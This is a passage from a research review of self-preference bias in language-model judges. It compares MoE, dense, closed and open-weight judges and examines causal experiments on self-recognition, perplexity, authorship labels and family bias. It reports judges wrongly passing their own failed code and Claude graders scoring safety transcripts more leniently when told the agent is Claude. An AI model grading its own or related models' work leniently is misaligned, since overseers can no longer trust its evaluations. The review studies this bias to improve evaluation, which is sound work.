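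The trade-off on MMLU is clearer in case counts than in percentages. The next table multiplies Roytburg and colleagues' number of failures for each Qwen2.5 judge by the probability that the judge picked its own answer, and by the residual left after the control.

| Judge | Failures tested | Expected wrong self-picks | Part left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 173 | 93 | 5 |
| 7B | 111 | 59 | 11 |
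| 14B | 70 | 42 | 9 |
| 32B | 66 | 45 | 11 |
| 72B | 50 | 31 | 10 |

The number of times a judge wrongly picks its own answer falls by two thirds from the smallest judge to the largest. The number of these picks that look like real self-preference stays at about ten from 7 billion parameters upwards, while the number of failures more than halves. The counts are rough because they cover only failures that Roytburg and colleagues could match with another model's.

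This explanation doesn't settle every conflict. Mahbub and Feng average their win rates over all contested questions, as the DBG score does, but still find more bias in the stronger judges. Neither pairwise measure contradicts Xu and colleagues' LLaMA2 results, which come from scores rather than comparisons.

For a leaderboard, a judge's overall bias in comparisons with the actual competitors matters most, and a larger judge is usually the better choice. Self-refinement depends more on how a model judges its wrong drafts, because correct drafts need no repair. A larger model will produce fewer wrong drafts, but its judgment may be least reliable on those drafts.

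## Comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense judges

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) judges favour their own answers slightly more than dense judges on average, but differences in developer, training and release date could easily explain the gap. Most of the evidence comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues, who tested 20 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters on the same 100 requests. The results for two versions of a single MoE model differ by more than the MoE and dense averages do. The evidence comparing closed and open-weight judges is even weaker, because most studies include only a few closed models.

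### Twenty judges on the same requests

The requests came from AlpacaEval, and most asked for a piece of writing, information or an explanation. Bias here is the residual self-preference defined earlier for answers of nearly equal quality. It is how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers.

The table gives sizes in billions of parameters. The third-to-last column shows how often the judge picked the same answer in both orders when neither answer was its own, which is roughly twice the baseline. The last two columns show the judge's bias and that bias divided by the baseline.

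| Judge | Design | Total | Active | Access | Same pick | Bias | Bias ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | MoE | 560 | 27 | open | 87% | +0.307 | +0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MoE | 671 | 37 | open | 68% | +0.226 | +0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | dense | 12 | 12 | open | 84% | +0.181 | +0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | dense | 27 | 27 | open | 83% | +0.152 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | MoE, reasoning | 235 | 22 | open | 70% | +0.124 | +0.35 |
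| Grok 3 Mini | undisclosed | – | – | closed | 80% | +0.100 | +0.25 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | MoE | 106 | 12 | open | 83% | +0.095 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235 | 22 | open | 83% | +0.090 | +0.22 |
| Grok 4 Fast | undisclosed | – | – | closed | 67% | +0.035 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | MoE | 671 | 37 | open | 74% | +0.024 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | dense | 3 | 3 | open | 1% | −0.001 | – |
| Kimi Linear | sparse hybrid | 48 | 3 | open | 71% | −0.043 | −0.12 |
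| Mistral Nemo | dense | 12 | 12 | open | 16% | −0.052 | −0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | dense | 8 | 8 | open | 16% | −0.060 | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MoE, reasoning | 671 | 37 | open | 21% | −0.097 | −0.92 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | not given, reasoning | – | – | open | 22% | −0.102 | −0.94 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | dense | 72 | 72 | open | 48% | −0.117 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | dense | 70 | 70 | open | 54% | −0.151 | −0.56 |
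| Hunyuan-A13B | MoE | 80 | 13 | open | 78% | −0.152 | −0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | – | – | closed | 84% | −0.229 | −0.54 |

The table corrects the paper's access labels for GLM-4.5-Air and Mistral Nemo. Two other entries in the paper are doubtful. It lists Kimi K2 Thinking as open but gives its size as undisclosed, which is contradictory. It also groups Kimi Linear with the dense models, although Kimi Linear uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token.

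The paper doesn't report separate averages for MoE and dense models. The mean bias, calculated from the table, is +0.10 for the six general-purpose MoE models and −0.01 for the seven dense ones. Adding the three other sparse models of known size (Qwen3-235B Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi Linear) lowers the MoE mean to +0.06.

The 95% interval for the gap between the group of six judges and the group of seven runs from about −0.08 to +0.29, so the true difference could be zero. The results for individual judges are much more precise. LongCat-Flash-Chat's interval, for example, is only 0.259 to 0.350 because it made over 1,300 comparisons. But more comparisons per judge can't make up for having only 13 models across the two designs.

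### Other differences between the two groups

DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same total size, active size and expert design, but their biases are +0.024 and +0.226. The difference of 0.20 is about twice the gap between the MoE and dense averages. The shared expert design can't explain this difference, but the newer version's different attention mechanism or further training could.

Among the dense models, both Gemma models favour their own answers, while the two larger Llama models favour other models' answers. The dense average would be −0.08 without the Gemma models and +0.04 without the Llama models, so it depends largely on which families the researchers included.

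Release dates may explain most of the gap. Four of the seven dense models (the three Llamas and Mistral Nemo) are from 2024, and their average bias is −0.07. The other three are from 2025 and average +0.07, close to the +0.10 of the six MoE models, which are all from 2025. There is no clear evidence that architecture matters much among models from the same year, but three dense models are too few to be conclusive.

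Older models may look self-critical because their answers really are worse. The two scoring models rated Llama 3.2 3B's answers as equal to a rival's in 1,004 of a possible 1,900 comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have matched much larger and newer ones that often. If the scorers missed real differences in quality, a fair judge would often be right to prefer the newer model's answer, whether or not that answer was its own.

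Image captioning provides a second, smaller comparison of designs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images caption 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. They put the judges' scores on a common scale, then calculated how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions was above the average score those captions received.

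All 12 models scored above zero, so all appeared to favour their own captions. DeepSeek-VL2, the only one identified as an MoE model, scored 1.33 when the judges could see human-written reference captions, which put it in the lower half. Without references it scored 2.00, the second highest. The dense InternVL2.5-8B scored highest both times, at about 3.0. Because DeepSeek-VL2's rank changed so much with the references, these scores provide little evidence about the effect of MoE design.

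These scores also don't measure how many points a judge adds to its own work. With 12 judges, the highest possible score is a little over 3, and a judge can approach it by adding very little to its own ratings if the other eleven agree closely. One outlying judge can also hide favouritism. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, which had rated Qwen's captions unusually low.

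### Judges that change their pick with the order

Some judges in the 20-model study have a bias near zero because they rarely made the same pick twice. If a judge is as consistent on its own pairs as on other models' pairs, its bias can't be further from zero than its baseline. Llama 3.2 3B's baseline is 0.007, so its bias would lie between −0.007 and +0.007 even if it always favoured itself when consistent. Its reported bias of −0.001 is therefore not evidence that it judges fairly.

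Dividing the bias by the baseline partly corrects for this. A value of −1 means the judge never picked itself in both orders, and +1 means it picked itself every time it was consistent, again assuming equal consistency on both kinds of pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the most negative raw bias in the study, but Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 score much lower on this scale. Each of those two picked itself in both orders less than 1% of the time.

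Correcting for inconsistent verdicts widens the gap between MoE and dense models, so these verdicts had obscured part of the difference. The six general-purpose MoE models average +0.25 and the dense models −0.27. The dense average excludes Llama 3.2 3B, whose ratio would be based on about seven self-picks. Including the three additional sparse models again narrows the gap, as it lowers the MoE average to +0.09. The MoE and dense models still differ in age and developer.

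The results for some reasoning models may reflect a technical failure. In the separate test on 100 pairs with one clearly better answer, DeepSeek-R1 picked that answer 55% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 51%, barely better than guessing, while Llama 3.1 8B picked it 77% of the time. R1 is unlikely to be a worse judge than such a small model. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, so the program may have cut off or misread the output of these reasoning models. If so, the problem doesn't affect all reasoning models, because Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 85% with the same prompt.

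GLM-4.5-Air's results are also hard to reconcile. It picked the better answer only 52% of the time when the two differed greatly in quality, yet on 83% of pairs with almost no difference, it picked the same answer whichever was shown first. A judge that was guessing would not be so consistent. Either GLM-4.5-Air had firm preferences unrelated to quality, or something went wrong in one of the two tests.

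### A fair test of the two designs

None of these studies compares a dense model with an MoE model trained on the same data. The 2024 translation results had the same weakness, and the ranking of the two designs reversed depending on the number of translations per sentence.

In a fair test, researchers would train a dense model and two MoE models on the same data, with the same recipe for instruction training. One MoE model would have as many active parameters as the dense model, and the other would have as many total parameters. Comparing the dense model with the first MoE model would show the effect of adding inactive parameters, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of using fewer parameters per token.

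The three models would probably differ in ability, so the researchers would also need to compare training checkpoints with the same accuracy. They would have to repeat the instruction training several times, since the two DeepSeek-V3 versions suggest that later training can change bias a great deal.

Each model would then take two tests. In the first, it would judge its own and other models' wrong answers against the same right answers, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control. In the second, it would score its own drafts on questions with an answer key, to measure self-bias. The two tests could lead to different conclusions about design.

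Adding more unrelated models would be much less efficient. The 13 models' biases vary so widely that researchers would need more than 30 models of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10.

### Capability and bias

Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that advanced capabilities are often unrelated to low bias, or even go with higher bias. Their data support the first claim. The correlation between a judge's bias and how often it picked the clearly better answer, calculated from the published figures, is 0.17 across all 20 judges and 0.15 among the 13 that passed the 80% threshold. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

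Judges of similar ability can have opposite biases. Of the 13 that passed, six had a bias above 0.08 and four had one below −0.08. LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked the better answer 87% of the time, had the highest bias in the study, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 84%, had the lowest. The paper calls the six self-favouring judges "Machiavellian", which implies a strategy that the experiment didn't test for.

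Some judges on opposite sides of the pass mark had similar scores. Gemma 3 12B failed with 78 out of 100 correct and Gemma 3 27B passed with 81, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper treats the smaller model's bias as practically meaningless and the larger model's as a serious defect, though the two biases are nearly the same.

Still, the researchers' advice to test a judge's ability and bias separately is sound. DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear passed the ability test with biases close to zero, and their picks were consistent enough to make those low figures meaningful.

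The paper's claims about task types are much less reliable, because two of its tables disagree. For Qwen3-235B Thinking, one table gives a bias of 0.86 on text generation, 0.54 on providing information and 0.47 on explanations. The other gives 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540. The last two columns look swapped for this model and several others, but a swap can't explain the difference in text generation. Gemma 3 27B's bias on text generation is −0.12 in one table and +0.117 in the other.

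Neither set of figures fits Qwen3-235B Thinking's overall bias of 0.124. The three categories cover 86% of the requests. Even with the lower figures, and counting each request equally, the remaining 14% would need an average bias of about −1.7, but the measure can't go below −1. The paper uses this model's task results to suggest that reasoning may reinforce overconfidence, but this has little support, especially since the other two reasoning models had negative overall biases.

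The categories are also odd. The researchers sorted requests by their main verb, and in the published list, a letter of recommendation appears under code implementation and an explanation of gene editing under text editing.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues propose reducing self-preference by having the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. They aim to weaken the halo effect described earlier.

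The researchers tried this on four judges that strongly preferred their own answers: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models. They report that bias fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less. If the 31.5% is the mean of the four reductions, the others averaged about 19%. If it is the fall in the judges' average bias, the others' combined bias fell by about 10%.

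The printed prompt also doesn't match the method. It tells the judge to consider the five qualities, decide on overall quality and output only one letter, so there are no separate choices to count. If the researchers used this prompt, they tested the effect of mentioning five qualities, and counting separate choices might work better or worse.

Part of the reduction could come from less consistent verdicts. If the longer prompt halved LongCat-Flash-Chat's consistency but the model still chose its own answers in the same share of consistent verdicts, its bias would fall from 0.31 to about 0.15 without the judge becoming any fairer. The researchers say the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers, but that doesn't show how consistent they were on close pairs. Publishing the new baselines would show whether lower consistency explains part of the reduction.

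Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict did not work as well, and it sometimes slightly increased the bias. The researchers didn't try either prompt on judges that undervalue their own answers, so it's unclear whether the five-part version would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge its own answers more fairly or even more harshly.

### Closed and open-weight judges

The 20-model study includes only three closed judges. Their average bias is −0.03, compared with +0.02 for the 17 open-weight ones. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, the closed average would be +0.07, so the comparison depends on a single model.

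Other studies also find large differences among closed judges. In the captioning experiment, GPT-4o had one of the lowest self-preference scores when references were available, 0.55, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest, 2.64. One of Gemini's captions mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their average, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761.

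In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how each of ten judges rated its own answers with how the other nine rated them. On a set of difficult requests called ArenaHard, the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On a second set, the range was −21% to +56%.

These percentages compare Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the percentages show the direction of the difference better than its size. A fair judge could also seem to overrate or underrate itself if the other judges share a preference.

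In the medical study described earlier, all six closed judges used a larger share of their possible rank bias than the two Qwen judges did, which suggests more self-preference in closed models. But Qwen is only one open-weight family, and the Gemma and LongCat results show that open-weight judges can also favour themselves strongly. Whether a model was closed also predicted little about how well it revised its answers, so access alone probably doesn't explain much about judging.

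### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Developers can test closed models in ways outsiders can't, and they sometimes publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports two tests of whether Claude recommends itself. In one, Claude chose the best AI model from a set of benchmark scores. In the other, it chose the best of several poems, each attributed to a different AI model.

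The researchers varied which name went with which scores or poem. Because the same poem could appear under any name, this isolated the effect of the name. They also ran controls with code names instead of real ones. They measured bias as how much more likely Claude was to choose an option when it was labeled as Claude's own.

| Model | Choosing by benchmark scores | Choosing a poem |
|---|---|---|
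| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | slightly favoured itself | favoured itself, least of the four |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | favoured itself much more | favoured itself |
| Claude Opus 4 | disfavoured itself | favoured itself |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | disfavoured itself | favoured itself |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 thus favoured options labelled with its name, but in the 20-model study it disfavoured its own text when the text was anonymous. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured its response to a label, while the 20-model study measured its response to the writing itself. Hiding model names on a leaderboard would therefore remove the bias caused by labels but not the bias caused by the writing.

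*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates such tests automatically. One model writes the scenarios, plays the user and scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7. With Claude Opus 4.1 running the tests, the tool ranked the same four Claude models in the same order as the system card.

This isn't fully independent confirmation, because the researchers gave the tool example conversations modelled on the system card's test, and the evaluator was one of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least biased in almost every variation. The ranking of the other three changed considerably depending on how much the evaluator reasoned. The tool reports the share of self-favouring conversations without subtracting a control, so a model that prefers its own option on merit can look biased.

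When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more before answering, its self-preference fell, especially between the medium and high settings. It increasingly identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing more evenly among the options. Declining is a good response for an adviser, but it wouldn't help an automated ranking that needs a verdict on anonymous text.

Anthropic used a different test in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, because it relies on Claude models to grade other Claude models' behaviour. Graders scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in transcripts, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. The prompt named either Claude or another developer's model as the source of the transcript, but a small Claude model that was not among the graders had produced all of them.

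Claude Haiku 4.5 scored more leniently when it believed the agent was Claude, particularly when the prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude too. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

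Haiku is Anthropic's small tier and Opus is a larger one, so these results suggest that more capable Claude models are less swayed by the Claude name, though tier is only a rough guide to size. The results are about the effect of a label, so they don't contradict the evidence that larger judges are more likely to defend their own wrong answers when they aren't told who wrote each answer.

A grader can also favour its own model family for reasons unrelated to the name on a transcript. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review of a later card, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a Claude grader and a Claude agent both considered the same risky action acceptable, the grader would be too lenient whatever name was on the transcript, and Anthropic's label test would show no bias.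 Detecting this leniency would require people or other developers' models to grade the same transcripts.

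## Experiments on why models favour their own text

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why a judge might favour its own text: it recognises the text as its own, it finds the text predictable, or the text is labelled as its own. The third has the clearest causal support, because changing the stated author shifts scores even when the text is unchanged. But judges also favour their own answers when no author is named, so labels can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for the first two reasons is weaker, because it comes mostly from correlations or from training that may have changed more than the researchers intended.

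### Training a model to recognise its own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether better self-recognition leads to more self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to choose which summary it had written and which it preferred. The self-recognition and self-preference scores are the model's average confidence in its own summary across both orders of the pair, so 0.5 is chance.

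Before any further training, only GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries well, scoring 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. It also had the strongest self-preference, at 0.71 and 0.91. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using half the articles for training and half for testing. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer at random, or always to answer "1". The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5.

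| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: self-preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own summary, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own summary, on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary, on CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, on CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| More readable, on CNN | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
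| Always "1", on CNN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-preference rose almost linearly with self-recognition, even on the collection the model hadn't trained on. The control models showed the same relationship, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of fine-tuning.

The controls also support another explanation, that training taught the model to pick the same kind of summary whatever the question. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary pushed both of its CNN scores below 0.2, even though the questions were about authorship and quality. It probably kept picking the longer summary, and its own were usually shorter. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise have answered "which do you prefer?" as if the question were "which did you write?". After that training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 chose its own XSUM summary in both orders 85% of the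 time on each question. Asking the trained model an unrelated question, such as which summary has more vowels, would help test this explanation. If it still picked its own summary, the training would have changed how it answers questions in general.

The Llama 2 results are less supportive. On one collection, training the model to count vowels raised its self-preference to 0.90, compared with 0.79 after full training on authorship, although recognition was about the same after both.

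Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one form of reverse causation, in which a model recognises its text because the text is better. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so the training hadn't improved the summaries. But humans didn't judge which summaries were better, so the study can't separate harmful from legitimate self-preference. The researchers say their experiments support the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference, without proving it.

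### Changing the words of an answer

Editing the text avoids the problems of retraining the judge. Mahbub and Feng did this in the reading-comprehension test described earlier, where each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short explanation. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to prefer that answer correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to identify the answer as its own. They then had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

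After the edits, the judges were better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Among four judges with published figures, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the other three improved by about three percentage points each. The edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality between the edited and original versions. It is therefore unlikely that the judges improved because the edits made the answers worse.

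Lost recognition doesn't convincingly explain all of the improvement either. Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% afterwards, yet it improved the most. Recognition fell by one to three percentage points for the other three judges. Swapping in two synonyms might also make an explanation less predictable to the model that wrote it, which would fit the second proposed cause just as well.

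Mahbub and Feng expected a stronger version of the edit to help more. They had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They conclude that when the answers no longer differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Shared belief is thus a fourth possible cause, and rewording alone is unlikely to remove it.

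Mahbub and Feng also tested whether a judge favours its own writing style or its own answer. The judge wrote the explanation for the competitor's correct option, and the competitor wrote the one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger models became more likely to pick the correct option, while the two smaller ones did not. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to stronger self-recognition in larger models, but it could also be that larger models write more persuasive explanations.

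### Predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, if it favours any text that it finds easy to predict. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens in a text. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "It is blue" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last word were "cerulean", with a probability of 1/128, the perplexity would be 16.

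*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured self-preference in eight LLM judges using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest in the study. Some of it may have arisen because the pairs GPT-4 lost were harder to judge, since people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs and its few losses were probably close.

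To test the effect of perplexity, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexities differed, then compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of six small open-weight judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. On average, each of the six judges' own text was more predictable to that judge, so a general preference for predictable text would produce self-preference.

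One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own text was more predictable to it, but its measured self-preference was slightly negative. Familiarity therefore isn't enough to produce self-preference in every model. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge whose bias most needed explaining. They added several Llama models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human verdicts on those models' own answers.

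The study also didn't change any answer's perplexity while keeping its quality fixed. Predictable answers may be clearer or more conventional, and a judge could reward those qualities more than people do without responding to predictability itself.

### Changing the stated author

Changing only the label on a text gives much cleaner evidence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on material none of them had written. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The judges then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every sentence came from the same list, the judges could not tell from the wording which model had made a selection.

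In the first experiment, the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Some scored their own selections higher and others scored them lower, with gaps from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Kimi's selections also scored well with other judges, so much of its gap may have been deserved. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges. The 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44 when they allowed the effect to differ between judges. The estimate fell to almost exactly zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

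The second experiment used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally. Each selection was then labelled sometimes as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02 points. The table shows how much each label changed a judge's scores from its unlabelled ones, and the last column gives the difference between the two changes.

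| Judge | Access | "Own" label | "Other" label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | closed | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
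| GPT-5.5 | closed | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored a selection higher when they believed it was their own. The average increase was 0.44 points for the closed models and 0.41 for the open-weight ones, so there was no clear difference between the two groups. The two Qwen models, one small and open-weight and the other commercial, responded almost identically, which hints that model family has an effect. The study can't isolate the effect of size because it has no series of models that are similar except in size.

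The label also affected scores for research proposals, though less strongly. Another model rewrote the proposals in a common style before the judges scored them. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Judges may associate their own work with ideas that are more original but harder to carry out.

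Chae and colleagues also argue that their first experiment counts against familiarity as an explanation, since judges showed no overall preference for their own characteristic selections. That argument is weak because they didn't measure perplexity. A model may often choose a particular sentence from a list even if its wording isn't especially predictable to the model, so their design may have removed familiarity along with style.

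Labels can also override a preference for the text itself. When Panickssery and colleagues put the wrong model names on XSUM summaries, GPT-4's self-preference score fell from 0.73 to 0.32, meaning GPT-4 now preferred the other author's summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either collection.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changed the judge's identity instead of the author's. Researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini and asked it to match positive and negative words with GPT or Gemini. In three of four repeat experiments, it gave every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for itself also reversed in three of the four, but less strongly. At least for names, a model's preference depends largely on which model it has been told it is.

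Self-refinement prompts can give the same kind of cue if they ask the critic to review "your previous answer". Removing those words is an easy precaution, but none of these experiments measured how much it would reduce self-bias in a refinement loop.

### Three explanations tested on the same data

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested length, perplexity and recognition together. Its 12 judges checked answers against lists of yes/no requirements. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each requirement was a test the program had to pass. In IFEval, it was a rule that code could check, such as a ban on commas. In HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, a majority vote of five models supplied the oracle labels, the judgments treated as correct.

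The researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

Ratio = wrong-pass rate for the judge's own answers ÷ average wrong-pass rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures and those of unrelated models at the same rate. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38.0%, but only 1.88% of the failed tests of the average unrelated model, so its ratio was 20.15. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely passes other models' failures. Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed a larger share of its own failures, 59.7%, but had a ratio of only 0.97, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a judge makes many mistakes.

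Difficulty probably inflates GPT-5's ratio too, since a strong model's errors are harder to spot. But the ratio was still 7.14 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code only with GPT-oss-120B's, on tests that both had failed. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a ratio that high, although the two programs may have failed for different reasons.

Model size had no consistent effect on the ratio. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 2.21 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.83 for the 235-billion-parameter one, and from 1.54 to 1.03 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. On IFEval, Qwen3's ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.30 over the same size range. The two GPT models had by far the highest ratios on LiveCodeBench.

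For the perplexity test, the researchers sorted all the answers by how predictable they were to each judge and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. For the recognition test, they asked each judge separately whether it had written an answer. Both tests used nine open-weight judges, while the length test used all 12.

| Answers compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
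| Most predictable quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own answers it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter of own answers | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of own answers | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges were still more lenient with their own failures when the other models' answers were about as predictable, so perplexity doesn't seem to explain all of their self-preference on code. It may explain some of it, since the nine judges' ordinary ratios average 1.79, though the researchers may have combined the judges differently. The matching is also coarse, because a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. On IFEval, the ratio dropped slightly below 1, so predictability could account for all of the small effect there. The other three quarters contain too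 few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

Recognition made the largest difference on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.88 for recognised answers and 0.72 for the rest. On IFEval, the two ratios were too close to distinguish. Even the LiveCodeBench gap doesn't show that recognition causes leniency. A judge may first wrongly decide that a program is correct, and then be more willing to claim it as its own. The pooled figures could also reflect differences between judges, if those that claim most of their code are also the most lenient with it. It would help to test failed programs that other models wrote but the judge claims, since leniency towards those couldn't come from true authorship.

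Self-preference also rose with program length on LiveCodeBench, but longer programs often solve harder problems, so the rise may be due more to difficulty than to length.

### Preference for related models

If judges also favour text by other models in their family, recognising their own text can't be the only cause. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other models in each judge's family. On LiveCodeBench, it was clearly above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost as lenient with each other's failures (1.62 and 1.70) as with their own (1.78 and 1.71). GPT-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's failures (8.95) than with its own (5.97), perhaps because GPT-5's errors were harder to find.

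Family bias depends on the task. Both Llama 4 judges were too lenient with models from their own family on code but relatively strict with them on HealthBench, where their ratios were 0.78 and 0.72. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family preference in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured judges' preference for answers from their own model family, without letting any judge assess its own answers. They used two model sizes from each of four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Counting how often each judge picked its own family's answers would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

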